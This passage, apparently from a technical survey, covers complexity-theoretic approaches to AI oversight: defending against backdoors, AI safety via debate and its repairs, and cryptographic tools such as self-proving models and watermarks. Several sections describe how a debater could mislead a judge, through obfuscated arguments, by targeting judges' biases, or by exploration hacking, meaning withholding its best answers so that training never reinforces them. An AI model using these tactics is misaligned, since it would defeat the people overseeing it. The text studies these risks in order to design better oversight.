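Some classes are defendable but not learnable, although the known example is contrived. It is a set of 2ⁿ functions whose labels come from a shared source of true randomness. No efficient learner can predict them, but any two differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker cannot choose an f* that stays close to f. AISI describes finding a natural class with this property as a central theoretical challenge. Christiano and colleagues suggest circuits of logarithmic depth as a candidate. These can compute the same functions as polynomial-size Boolean formulas.

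| Class of functions | Efficiently learnable? | Efficiently defendable? |
|---|---|---|
| Decision trees of polynomial size, uniform inputs | Unknown from random examples; yes with label queries | Yes, with one run of the tree |
| Functions that read a shared random source | No | Yes, because the attacker has no valid move |
| Circuits of logarithmic depth | No, if a problem related to breaking RSA is hard | Open |
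| All circuits of polynomial size | No, if one-way functions exist | No, if one-way functions and iO exist |

AISI's question about small circuits that call heuristic functions offers another approach to the gap. Interpretability research may one day reveal a model's top-level plan without explaining its parts. That plan might be too small to contain anything like a punctured key, in which case a defender could perhaps check it for triggers.

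Smallness may not be enough. The unexplained parts could contain the trigger, so the defender would still need some limit on what each part can do. Some cryptography also fits into very small circuits. In the local generators that Daniely and Vardi used, each output bit depends on only a fixed number of seed bits, however long the seed, yet the output is conjectured to look random.

AISI also asks about a harder task, "eliciting bad contexts", in which the defender has no suspect input and must use the model alone to construct situations in which it would behave maliciously. A method for doing this could give developers training data that resembles those situations. It is an open question whether the task is possible in any non-trivial case, even for small circuits with heuristic parts.

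## Can a limited judge get correct answers from more capable AI systems by debate?

An overseer who cannot judge a capable AI system directly might do better by making such systems argue for their answers. Complexity theorists have studied a similar arrangement, the interactive proof, since the 1980s. A powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a limited verifier that a statement is true. The verifier runs in polynomial time, may toss coins and may ask follow-up questions. An honest prover must be able to convince the verifier of any true statement, and no prover may convince the verifier of a false one except with small probability.

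### Checking a count without counting

The formula φ from the first section has four satisfying assignments. Suppose a prover claims that it has five. With three variables the verifier can simply count, but the following method also works when there are far too many assignments to try:

1. The two sides replace φ with a polynomial that equals 1 when φ is true and 0 when it is false, x + y + z − 2xy − 2xz − 2yz + 4xyz. They do all arithmetic modulo 101.
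2. The verifier asks for the sum of this polynomial over the four settings of y and z, with x left as an unknown. The answer is a straight line in x, and its values at 0 and 1 must add up to the claimed total. The true line is the constant 2, so a prover who claims five has to send a different line.
3. The verifier replaces x with a random number from 0 to 100. Two different lines meet at most once, so with probability at least 100/101 the prover now has to defend a false value.
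4. They do the same for y and then z. No unknowns remain, and the verifier evaluates the polynomial.

The lie goes undetected with probability at most 3/101. A formula with 300 variables needs 300 rounds, a larger prime and usually curves instead of lines, but the verifier never goes through the assignments one by one. Adi Shamir extended this method from counting to every problem in PSPACE. No problem outside PSPACE has an interactive proof, so IP, the class of problems with interactive proofs, equals PSPACE. A verifier that only reads a written proof, without flipping coins or asking questions, can check answers only to problems in NP.

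In the last step the verifier may need the polynomial's value at a point such as x = 37, y = 5 and z = 88, which it can compute from the formula. A person can judge whether a contract clause is fair, but that judgement has no formula to evaluate at such points. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that IP = PSPACE is no longer true in general once the computation can consult a black box, such as a person who answers questions. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, explain intuitively that if the result depends on all of the black box's answers, a verifier with a single prover has to check them all. A second prover who wants the opposite verdict can remove this difficulty by telling the verifier which answers to check.

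### The 2018 theorem

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other in a zero-sum game. Both systems answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which one gave the most true and useful information.

"AI Safety via Debate" models the human judge as an arbitrary polynomial-time algorithm and assumes that the debaters play optimally. A judge working alone can settle questions in P. If one system, Alice, gives an answer with supporting evidence that the judge can check, the judge can settle questions in NP. If a second system, Bob, can reply, Alice wins only if she has a statement that survives every reply, and the judge can settle questions in Σ₂ᴾ, the next level of the polynomial hierarchy. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question,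 the judge can settle every question in PSPACE.

The proof uses the game of alternating choices. Suppose Alice claims that for all x and all y there is a z that makes φ true. Bob picks x and y, Alice picks z, and the judge evaluates φ once. With 300 variables there are far too many possible plays to examine, but the judge sees only one. If both sides play perfectly, whoever is right about the claim wins.

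A debate about a count of primes works in a similar way. There are 172 primes below 1,024. If Alice says 173, she must also say how many lie below 512 and how many lie above. The true numbers are 97 and 75, so at least one of hers is wrong, and Bob points to that half. She then splits that half and gives a count for each part. After ten rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests for primality. For primes below 2¹⁰⁰ the debate takes 100 rounds, while the fastest known way of counting them takes about 2⁵⁰ steps.

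Whether debate works depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They treat this as an empirical question whose answer may vary between settings, and describe the complexity results only as analogies. Their one experiment used images of handwritten digits. A classifier that saw six pixels of each image was right 59.4 per cent of the time, and 88.9 per cent when two debaters chose the pixels. But the debaters could not lie about a pixel's value, so the experiment shows little about arguments whose statements may be false.

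### Which separations make debate worthwhile

If P = PSPACE, the judge could settle every such question alone. If NP = PSPACE, one system could always give the judge a proof to check, and a second system would add nothing. Debate therefore improves on direct checking only if NP ≠ PSPACE. Nobody has proved this, but it would follow from NP ≠ coNP, because PSPACE is closed under complement (swapping the yes and no answers to a PSPACE problem gives another PSPACE problem). Debates with a fixed number of turns need stronger assumptions. If P = NP, the polynomial hierarchy equals P, and the judge could settle alone any question that such a debate could settle.

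In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano added cross-examination to debate, which lets a debater make the opponent commit to individual details of an argument too long to read out. With optimal play, this variant can solve the problems in NEXP, the class of problems whose yes-answers have proofs of exponential length. Complexity theorists have proved that NEXP is larger than NP, so this variant does not need a conjecture. But debaters would need exponential resources to play optimally.

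### What optimal play assumes

Evan Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) compares several oversight methods by the complexity classes they access. A method accesses a class if, for every problem in the class, a polynomial-time human has some training strategy that makes every optimal model answer correctly, even if the human can't verify the answers. Hubinger notes that if we count only what the human can verify, debate reaches NP rather than PSPACE.

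| Class | Methods shown to reach it |
|---|---|
| P | Training a model to imitate a person |
| PSPACE | Debate; amplification, in which a model imitates a person who can consult the model; recursive reward modelling, in which trained models help a person to evaluate new ones |
| EXP (exponential time) | Market making, in which one model predicts a person's final opinion and another tries to change the prediction |
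| NEXP | Debate with cross-examination |
| R (everything a program can decide, however long it takes) | Amplification or market making with pointers to texts too long to read |

These are lower bounds, and a later post raised the bound for plain amplification to EXP. The proof for amplification requires little of the human. The question describes a computer program partway through its run. The human works out the program's next step and asks the model what happens from there. An optimal model imitates this human perfectly, so it must be right when one step remains, then when two remain, and so on back to the beginning. The run may have 2¹⁰⁰ steps, but nobody carries them out, because the definition of an optimal model already implies the right answer.

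A commenter on Hubinger's post objected that if P ≠ PSPACE, and if physical machines can solve only problems in P, then nobody can build the optimal debaters that the theorem describes, so a safety argument about them doesn't apply to the systems people actually train. The objection is a good one, because the conjecture that makes the theorem valuable also makes optimal play infeasible. Another commenter replied that it is still useful to know what optimal debaters would do, just as it is useful to know that a learning algorithm would converge given unlimited data and computing power. The second commenter added that complexity classes describe how difficulty grows with problem size, whereas people have fixed limits. A person can solve a satisfiability problem with fewer than ten clauses but can't multiply a trillion numbers, although multiplication is in P.

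Both replies are reasonable, but neither shows that small flaws in the debaters lead to only small errors in the answers. In some debates, an honest debater with realistic abilities almost always loses.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Let N be the product of two random 1,024-bit primes, and suppose Alice claims that N is prime. A fast test shows both debaters that it isn't. Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that each contains no factor of N. At least one of these ten claims is false, but to know which, Bob would have to know roughly where a factor lies, and nobody knows an efficient way to find that out. He picks a range, Alice divides it again, and they repeat this until they reach a single number. That number almost certainly isn't a factor, so the judge rejects Bob's challenge and Alice wins.

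In the obfuscated arguments problem, which Barnes described in 2020, a dishonest debater breaks an easy question into subclaims in such a way that both sides know there is a mistake somewhere but neither can find it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) note in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that such arguments also arose unplanned in Barnes's earlier experiments, which suggests that training might gradually lead debaters to use them.

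Alice's trick depends on a complexity conjecture. Her mistake is easy to check once someone points it out, so finding it is an NP search problem. If P = NP and the judge follows a known program, Bob can find the flaw quickly and the obfuscation fails. Computational hardness hinders oversight here, as it does for hidden triggers. In the example with primes, the trick requires factoring to be hard.

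### First repair: write the whole argument out

In doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the honest debater to win in polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The argument must have a complete version that a person could in principle check step by step. An honest debater has enough computing time to check every step and find any mistake, and the judge then examines only the disputed step.

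Suppose the full argument takes T steps and uses S units of memory. The honest debater needs time of order T log T, the judge's procedure takes time of order S log T, and the number of questions to a human stays constant however large T is. For a contract with a million steps of supporting reasoning, a person may have to look at only a handful. This saving in human time can matter a good deal when a small drafting error could cost millions. It does not depend on P ≠ PSPACE, since T is polynomial and a judge with enough time could do all the work alone.

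Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend the result to judges whose answers are partly random, as long as each answer is drawn independently, and they checked the main theorem for this case in Lean. During training, the debaters predict human judgements from what they have learned, and only the judge's questions go to real people. After training, no human takes part. The user trusts the first system's output unless the second points out a flaw.

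These rules exclude Alice's argument about N, because the full version would list around 2¹⁰²⁴ divisions. They also exclude many legitimate arguments that are too long to write out, and people most need help with those. In a debate about software, a debater would have to document how and why every part of the code works before anyone questioned it.

### Second repair: estimate where the mistakes are

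Prover-estimator debate still lets the debaters expand only part of an argument. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into q subclaims. Bob, the estimator, assigns each subclaim a probability and doesn't have to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. They then repeat the process on that subclaim, for d rounds in total, and a human judges the last subclaim. In each round, Alice's reward is proportional to Bob's error, provided she was right about its direction.

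Suppose Alice uses ten subclaims, one of them is false, and neither she nor Bob can tell which. Bob gives each a 10 per cent chance of being false. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she does the same in the next two rounds, the error falls to about 0.001, and her reward is almost zero. Obfuscation no longer helps Alice, because she has to find a mistake in Bob's estimates to be rewarded.

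The drawback is that Bob can also cast doubt on a correct argument by giving each of many subclaims a small chance of being false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion changes with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε. Suppose a conclusion holds if most of nine studies support it. If six do, at least two of those six must be wrong to change the conclusion, so ρ is 6/2 = 3. If the conclusion holds only when all nine support it, and all nine do, ρ is 9.

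The main theorem has two parts:

- If Alice can correctly answer every subclaim and her argument is ρ-stable, both for all but a share γ of questions, she can earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on all but a share 2γ of them, whatever Bob does.
- Whatever strategy Alice uses, some Bob keeps her average earnings to at most her rate of correct answers times 1/ρ^(d+1), plus a small margin η.

Alice therefore earns the most by answering correctly. Only the first part requires stability, so the protocol should reject an unstable argument even when it is true, but should not reward a false one. The guarantee is an average over questions, so Alice can still get away with a wrong answer to a particular question. It also requires a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice settles on a strategy before Bob chooses his.

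Bob needs more computing power than Alice. The theorem gives him a circuit of size of order q · 2^(3q) · n · d²/η², where n is the length of the question and each gate may run Alice's entire model. With nine studies at each of three levels, 1/ρ^(d+1) is 1/81. If η is a tenth of that, the circuit needs about 7 × 10¹⁵ gates for each bit of the question, ignoring constant factors. A much smaller Bob may do well in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee one. It also doesn't provide a way to train Bob. The proof improves his estimates by comparing them with the true answers, which generally take exponential time to compute, and shows only that a suitable circuit exists.

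The main theorem in the 2025 preprint was wrong because it defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, meaning the chance that one subclaim is true given the answers to others. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the mistake, and the July 2026 version corrects it by using each subclaim's probability on its own.

### Third repair: choose a subclaim at random

The corrected definition led the same three researchers and Jonah Brown-Cohen to a simpler protocol. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) considers an AI system that has written a social-science paper and claims that most of the literature supports one of the paper's assumptions. Suppose there are 99 earlier papers and Alice says that 66 of them are sound and support her. If she is wrong that a majority do, the true number is at most 49, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. Bob doesn't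 need to know which papers are bad, because if he picks one of the 66 at random, he has about one chance in four of hitting a false claim.

If Alice says that 50 papers support her, a single false claim is enough to change the result, and Bob has only a one in 50 chance of finding it. Under the protocol, Alice loses if Bob shows that her argument is too sensitive to one error. The table gives the figures for other claims.

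| Papers that Alice says support her, out of 99 | False claims needed for the majority to be wrong | Bob's chance of hitting one | Sensitivity ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 80 | 31 | 39% | 2.6 |
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 2.0 |

The general measure is fractional block sensitivity, ρ. A set of subclaims is sensitive if reversing Alice's answers to all of them would change her conclusion. Each subclaim is given a weight of zero or more, and ρ is the smallest possible total weight for which every sensitive set has a weight of at least 1. With 66 supporting papers, each of them gets a weight of 1/17 and the other papers get zero, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9.

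Bob picks each subclaim with probability equal to its weight divided by ρ. If Alice's conclusion is false, her wrong answers form a sensitive set, because correcting them would change the conclusion. That set has a weight of at least 1, so Bob picks one of her wrong answers with probability at least 1/ρ. Alice then has to defend that answer with another set of subclaims, and the same reasoning applies at every level. After d levels, a human judges one final claim, and Alice loses with probability at least 1/ρ^d if she lied.

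Suppose the argument has three levels, with 99 subclaims under each claim and two thirds of them supposedly true. Rounding ρ up to 4, the chance that one run of the debate exposes a lie is at least 1 in 64 (4³). If Bob and the judge run the debate 293 times, they expose a lie with probability above 99 per cent. This takes 293 human judgements, while the complete argument has 99³ = 970,299 final claims. An honest Alice with a suitable argument never loses a run, so the judge can reject her answer after a single loss.

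This protocol guarantees more than its predecessor. It works for every individual question, and honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does, which Li and colleagues expect to make training more stable. It also handles the argument about N. "No range contains a factor" fails if any of its ten subclaims fails, so ρ is 10, and Alice loses at once if the limit is 4. Each further division multiplies the number of runs needed by ten.

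AISI has raised the concern that most real computations include at least one unstable step, such as restating the question, where a single error would invalidate everything that follows. Under the new measure, one such step adds little to ρ. If the conclusion needs both a correct restatement and a majority of the 99 papers, the restatement gets a weight of 1, which raises ρ from 3.9 to 4.9. Arguments with many indispensable steps, such as mathematical proofs, are harder to handle. If a conclusion needs all 99 of its subclaims, ρ is 99. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest asking debaters to prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and using debate for messier evidence.

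### A limit that holds even if P = PSPACE

Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol of this kind can do much better. They combine Bob and the judge into a single checker, show it the whole tree of subclaims, and let it talk to Alice without limit. It can learn human judgements on the final claims only by asking about them one at a time. If every step of the argument has sensitivity at least ρ and no two final claims need the same human judgement, then a checker that is wrong with probability at most ε < ½ must ask at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^d questions.

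For ρ = 4, d = 3 and an error of at most 10 per cent, the checker must ask at least 52 questions. The proof shows that for any checker who asks m questions, there is a sensitive set of final claims such that the checker asks about at least one of them with probability at most m/ρ^d. Reversing the human judgements on that set changes the right answer, but the checker usually behaves exactly as before.

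The bound counts questions, not running time, so it needs no complexity conjecture and would hold even if P = PSPACE. It also counts the human judgements that Bob looks up or predicts himself, so it is consistent with doubly-efficient debate, where the human answers very few questions. Bob still has to go through the full argument in doubly-efficient debate, which would mean 970,299 final claims in the example.

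There are two ways around the bound. One is to let Bob exploit the limits on Alice's computing power, which the proof does not take into account. The other is to use more information about human judgement than the answers people give. Shamir's method requires something like the program that produces the judgements, which Li and colleagues find implausible for people. Chen, Kalai and Xi show that a single prover is enough if the result stays correct when a small share of answers are wrong, or if the black box is a simple polynomial.

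### How much of a debate must the judge read?

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines the debate query complexity of a function as the smallest number of bits a judge must read to always reach the right verdict when the debaters have unlimited computing power.

Suppose the function has a circuit with s gates, each with two inputs. Alice writes down the value of every gate for the given input. Bob either names one gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs or accepts her work. The judge reads the name of the gate, which takes about log₂ s bits, and then three more bits for the gate's value and its two inputs. The circuit for φ has eleven gates, so four bits identify the gate and the judge reads seven bits in total. For a circuit with a million gates, the judge reads 23 bits.

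The same trick works on the judge of any debate, since Alice can write out the judge's procedure for Bob to check. So a judge can settle a function by reading O(log n) bits, where n is the input length, exactly when the function is in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE with a polynomial amount of fixed advice for each input length. If the function depends on every input bit, the judge must read at least log₂ n bits, and letting the judge toss coins lowers this minimum by at most about three bits.

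For an input of a million bits, Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a figure of about 20 queries, whatever the problem's complexity, but this is the minimum. The upper bound is 43 if the judge's original procedure takes a circuit of n² gates, where n is the number of input bits. Both numbers are small, but the bits the judge queries include the address of the disputed step, and somebody still has to understand the step itself.

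It may be very hard to prove that any particular problem needs more. If a function in NP had a debate query complexity of at least log₂ n + 6, the upper bound would imply that all its circuits have at least 8n gates. The best known lower bound for an explicit function is about 5n for these circuits, which have to build parity out of "and" and "or". (The record of 3.1n in the first section is for circuits that may use any two-input gate.) So nobody can currently prove that any problem in NP requires even six bits more than the trivial minimum, and doing so would be a breakthrough in circuit lower bounds. We therefore don't know whether judges can always manage with so little reading, or whether some problems need more and we can't yet prove it.

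### When judges make the same mistakes

All these theorems treat human judgement as the final authority, but people make mistakes. Even random mistakes are a problem for the third protocol. If the judge wrongly rules against Alice in 1 per cent of runs, an honest Alice has only about a 5 per cent chance of passing all 293. Bob and the judge would have to compare her loss rate with the rate expected of a liar, which may be as low as 1.6 per cent. This would take many more runs or several judges per claim.

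Systematic mistakes are worse, because asking again doesn't help. AISI notes that human biases are highly correlated across time and between judges. Suppose each of the 66 supporting papers has a 5 per cent chance of fooling the judge. If these errors are independent, the chance that 17 or more papers fool the judge is below one in ten million. If the errors share one cause, such as a statistical mistake that nobody in the field recognises, they may all occur together, and the chance could be 5 per cent. Stability limits the chance of a wrong conclusion to about ρε, or 20 per cent here, however the errors are correlated. But a debater that trains against human judges can look for topics on which they err, where ε may be close to 1.

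AISI asks whether the estimator in a debate could block questions that exploit a known bias, but no protocol published so far provably does so. Using debate for high-stakes decisions would therefore require measuring how judges err when a capable system tries to mislead them.

Training is another source of doubt. Chen, Kalai and Xi object that debate needs two systems of equal ability, at least one of which is truthful. The later protocols partly answer the objection about equal ability, because in doubly-efficient debate the honest side can beat a far stronger opponent, and in the third protocol Bob only has to sample correctly. In all of them, training is supposed to make the systems truthful, so the protocols don't assume truthfulness at the start. But training has to find the honest strategy, and AISI warns of exploration hacking, in which a debater avoids giving its best answers so that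 training never reinforces them. The experiments so far are modest. Li and colleagues cite several in which debate helped limited language models judge other models' answers more accurately.

### No statement of alignment to verify

An interactive proof needs a precise statement to prove, and nobody has written one for "this system is aligned". Debate relies on human judgement instead, which changes what the theorems guarantee. In all of them, the correct answer is defined as the one that follows from the human judgements on which the argument rests. If people would approve a harmful plan after examining every step, then approval is the correct answer, and an ideal debate will produce it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write about verifying the alignment of AI systems, but they prove only that a short debate can reproduce the verdict of a very long human review.

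Debate could still be useful, because many safety questions are narrower than alignment and people would judge them well if they had time. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, one system writes a large change to a program and another looks for faults. The dispute narrows from the whole change to one function, then to one library call, and finally to which version of the library is in use, which a person can look up. Developers could use such verdicts as rewards in training, or as evidence for particular steps in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to deploy. Someone would still have to show that those steps together establish that the system is safe.

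Even a long review would not settle some questions, and the theorems guarantee nothing about the answers to those. AISI therefore wants a formal definition of honesty that is weaker than correctness, so that a debate could at least be shown to return the system's best guess. It tentatively proposes requiring that no small circuit built from the debaters' own abilities be much better than chance at telling the system's correct answers from its incorrect ones. A system that met this standard could still be wrong, but it would have no efficient way to recognise its mistakes.

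## Which safety tools work only if some problems are hard?

Some safety tools get their guarantee from the hardness of a problem. Encryption is one example, and others include several methods for certifying what an AI system computed or where a text came from. If the conjecture behind one of these tools is false, the protection disappears. For developers training models, planning or looking for backdoors, however, hardness is an obstacle, and a false conjecture would help them.

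### Proofs and arguments

The previous section's method for checking a count of satisfying assignments catches a false count with probability at least 98/101, however powerful the prover is. Cryptographers call this statistical soundness and reserve the word "proof" for protocols that have it. They call a protocol an "argument" if it has only computational soundness, which means that messages that would convince the verifier of a false statement may exist, but a polynomial-time prover has only a negligible chance of finding one if the conjecture the protocol relies on is true.

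People accept the weaker guarantee of arguments because arguments can be far shorter than proofs. Suppose a prover and a verifier who keeps no secrets exchange b bits about whether a formula is satisfiable. There are at most about 2^b possible conversations, and a program can go through all of them to work out the best prover's chance of success. If the protocol is sound against every prover, the program can tell from that chance whether the formula is satisfiable. A proof of this kind that needed only √L bits for a formula of length L would therefore let the program decide satisfiability in about 2^√L steps, which the satisfiability hypothesis (SH) rules out. Arguments can be shorter because they only need to be sound against provers who don't have time to search all the conversations.

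An AI system runs on physical hardware, so computational soundness covers it too, however capable it is. The conjectures are about all efficient algorithms, including those nobody has discovered. (Whether a capable system might discover one that refutes the conjecture is a question for the next section.)

### A commitment made of hashes

Suppose Alice, an AI system, has queried a database a million times and drawn a conclusion from the answers. The user doesn't want to read the whole list, so Alice commits to it. She uses a hash function H, which compresses 512 bits to 256. She turns each entry into 256 bits, hashes neighbouring entries in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until only one 256-bit value, the root, is left. She sends only the root. If the user later asks for entry 70,000, Alice sends that entry and the 20 hashes that sit beside its path to the root, which take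 up 640 bytes. The user recomputes the path and checks that the result matches the root.

Alice might try to open the same entry as both "yes" and "no". The two paths would start from different strings and end at the same root, so somewhere along the way two different inputs to H must have given the same output, which is called a collision. Collisions must exist, because H has 2²⁵⁶ times as many inputs as outputs, and a prover with unlimited time could find them. H is collision-resistant if no polynomial-time algorithm finds a collision with more than negligible probability. (Strictly, a random key picks H from a family of functions, because for any single function there is some program with a collision written into it.) For a well-designed H with 256-bit outputs, the best general attack takes about 2¹²⁸ evaluations.

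Joe Kilian used such commitments in 1992 to build short arguments for every problem in NP. The prover first rewrites an ordinary proof in a longer, redundant form, in which any false claim causes errors in so many places that a few random checks will probably find one. She commits to the long version, the verifier names some random places, and she opens them. She has to commit before she learns which places the verifier will check, because otherwise she could make up entries to suit. If she could find collisions, she could do this even after committing.

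Collision-resistant hashing is enough for Kilian's construction, though other constructions may need only a weaker assumption. Collision-resistant hashing implies one-way functions and follows from the hardness of LWE, but nobody knows how to build it from one-way functions alone.

### Models that prove their own answers

A held-out test measures how often a model is right, but not whether a particular answer is right. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues train a model to give an answer and then prove it to a verifier, a short program that a person has written and analysed. For any question, the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s, whatever the model does. A model's verifiability, β, is the share of questions on which it convinces the verifier. The model is right at least β − s of the time, and the user can discard any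 answer the verifier rejects.

Their experiment used greatest common divisors. The greatest common divisor of 212 and 159 is 53, and the proof consists of the coefficients 1 and −1, because 1 × 212 − 1 × 159 = 53. The verifier checks this sum and checks that 53 divides both 212 and 159. Any common divisor of the two numbers must also divide the sum, so none can be larger than 53. No false claim can pass these checks, so s is zero and the guarantee requires no conjecture. For 212 and 106, for example, a model might claim 53, which divides both, but every sum of this form is a multiple of 106, so no coefficients give 53.

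Amit and colleagues propose two training methods. In transcript learning, the model imitates conversations that the verifier accepted. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, the model produces its own answers and proofs, and the training algorithm updates its weights only when the verifier accepts. The second method needs no example proofs, but it does need a model that already succeeds some of the time. They trained a transformer with 6.3 million parameters on pairs of numbers up to 10,000 and tested it on 1,000 new pairs:

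| Training | Correct answers | Answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript learning, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcript learning with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

After plain transcript learning, the model answered almost every question correctly but left more than a third of its correct answers unproved. A user who insisted on proofs would have rejected many correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. Verifier feedback helped, but training with it took more than a month on one graphics processor. Adding the intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm to the training examples worked better and took far less time. The model also proved some answers that needed more steps than the examples showed, so it had learned more than how to copy the procedure.

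These are small results from 2024. Amit and colleagues describe training language models on automatically checkable rewards, a later and widely used method, as an implementation of their second method. However, the worst-case guarantee comes from the verifier, so users have it only if the verifier also runs when they use the model.

For other tasks, example proofs can be hard to find, and it is sometimes easier to generate them backwards. For example, one can get a large prime p together with the factors of p − 1 by picking some primes, multiplying them, adding 1 and testing whether the result is prime. Choosing p first and then factoring p − 1 would generally be infeasible. Amit and colleagues warn that a model trained on examples generated backwards may learn patterns specific to the generator instead of the general skill.

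Each task also needs its own verifier, and for many tasks nobody can write one. In *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024), Hammond and Adam-Day train the verifier as well as the prover, so that a weaker model learns to question a stronger one. This extends the idea to tasks such as judging whether a program is correct, but it replaces a hand-written verifier's theorem about every possible prover with test results against particular provers. A stronger model could later find a false claim that the trained verifier accepts, and this would not refute any conjecture. AISI lists as open questions which problems allow provable guarantees in this setting and whether such guarantees are provably impossible for any problem that people want solved in practice.

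### Proofs about computations that ask for outside information

One false answer from the database might reverse Alice's conclusion. Chen and colleagues need only one prover if the computation is robust, meaning that its result stays the same when at most a fraction ε of the outside answers are wrong.

Suppose ε is 1 per cent. If Alice's conclusion is false, more than 10,000 of the million answers in her list must be wrong, and 459 random checks will find at least one of them with probability above 99 per cent. In the argument version of the protocol, Alice commits to her list of questions and answers with a hash tree. She uses Kilian's method to show that she knows a list that matches the tree's root and leads to her conclusion. The verifier then picks random entries, has her open them, and checks her answers by querying the database.

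Chen and colleagues also give a version that is sound against every prover. Instead of a hash, Alice sends a checksum from an error-correcting code. Two different lists never share a checksum if both are close enough to the true one, so the checksum can commit her to a single list without relying on any conjecture. But the checksum has to be longer when the list may contain more errors. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the verifier's work in this version includes a term of order ε times the number of questions times the depth of the circuit, which is 10,000 times the depth in the example. The hardness assumption lets the argument version reduce the corresponding term to 1/ε, or 100, and use a constant number of rounds instead of a number that grows with the depth.

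Li and colleagues point out that the robustness condition is a special case of low sensitivity in debate, in which every answer has the same weight. They add that the single-prover protocol needs an explicit circuit from the start, whereas a debater can invent subclaims during the debate.

A long-running AI assistant keeps computing after every message, so its proof must cover each new step. *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (Goldwasser and Kalai, 2026) constructs short arguments that the prover can update after each step without storing or repeating earlier steps. The verifier doesn't have to interact with the prover. The arguments' security depends on LWE being hard, in most cases even for some attacks that take more than polynomial time.

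For robust computations, the verifier holds a secret key that determines which outside answers it will check. Goldwasser and Kalai prove that if the public parameters are short, no deterministic verifier that anyone can run is secure for all robust computations while checking only a small share of the answers. Roughly, a cheating prover can work out in advance which answers such a verifier will check. Their example is a program that asks Q yes-or-no questions and reports the majority.

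Auditors and customers would rather have a certificate that anyone can check. To provide one, Goldwasser and Kalai require the source of the information to sign each answer digitally. The computation then doesn't need to be robust, and the verifier doesn't need to contact the source. A prover would have to forge a signature to get a false answer past the verifier. This is practical for a database whose owner can sign entries. But the signature shows only who gave an answer, and the owner may have signed a mistake.

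Both constructions assume that the cryptography stays secure against attackers who can also query the outside source. This seems safe if the source is a table of laboratory results, but it is a much stronger assumption if the source is a powerful AI system that answers any question.

### Watermarks that nobody else can see

A watermark certifies where a generated text came from. A language model computes the probability of each next token and then draws one at random. In *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (2023), Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir keep these probabilities unchanged but replace the randomness in the draws with the output of a keyed pseudorandom function, like F_k in the section on learning.

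The scheme represents each token as a string of bits, so the model makes a series of choices between 0 and 1. If the model assigns probability p to the next bit being 1, the scheme uses F_k to compute a number u between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if u is at most p. The input to F_k is the bit's position and the opening of the text, which the model writes with ordinary randomness.

Anyone with the key can recompute every u from the text. The detector gives each bit a score of ln(1/u) if it is 1 and ln(1/(1 − u)) if it is 0. In text unrelated to the key, the scores average 1. In watermarked text they are higher, because the model tends to output 1 when u is small. If each of 1,000 bits was equally likely to be 0 or 1, the expected total is 1,693, compared with about 1,000, give or take 32, for unrelated text. If the model gave one value a 99 per cent probability for every bit, the expected total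 is only 1,056, which is too close to 1,000 to distinguish reliably from unrelated text. This kind of watermark is therefore unreliable in short or predictable texts.

The scheme promises that no efficient user without the key can tell the watermarked model from the original, even after sending it many prompts. If one-way functions exist, this follows by a reduction. Suppose some program D could tell the two models apart. We could use D to break F_k:

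1. Take an unknown function g, which is either F_k or truly random.
2. Run the language model with g in place of F_k and show the texts to D.
3. Guess that g is F_k if D reports a watermark, and that g is random otherwise.

D receives text from the watermarked model if g is F_k, and from exactly the original model if g is random, because every u is then a fresh random number. The exception is when two texts share an opening, so that g receives the same input twice. If every opening contains at least 128 bits of randomness, the chance that any two of a million texts share one is below 10⁻²⁶. So if D could tell the two models apart, it could tell F_k from a random function almost as well, which no efficient algorithm can do if F_k is pseudorandom.

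This proof also addresses the commercial worry that the watermark might make the texts worse. Any efficient test that could measure a loss of quality would serve as D, so the watermark causes no loss that such a test could measure.

### Marks that survive editing

The detector needs the opening of the text intact, but an editor may change it. *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Christ and Gunn, 2024) addresses this with codes that produce strings that look random to anyone without the key. Someone with the key can recognise the strings even after some of the bits have changed.

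The key is a list of parity checks, each a small set of positions whose bits add up to 0 modulo 2 in every codeword. The encoder picks a codeword and flips some of its bits at random. Suppose each check covers ten positions, and a tenth of the bits are wrong after the encoder's flips and an editor's changes. Each check then fails about 45 per cent of the time, as with the ten noisy clues in the first section. In a random string it would fail half the time. Out of 10,000 checks, about 5,537 hold in the marked string, compared with 5,000, give or take 50, in an unrelated one.

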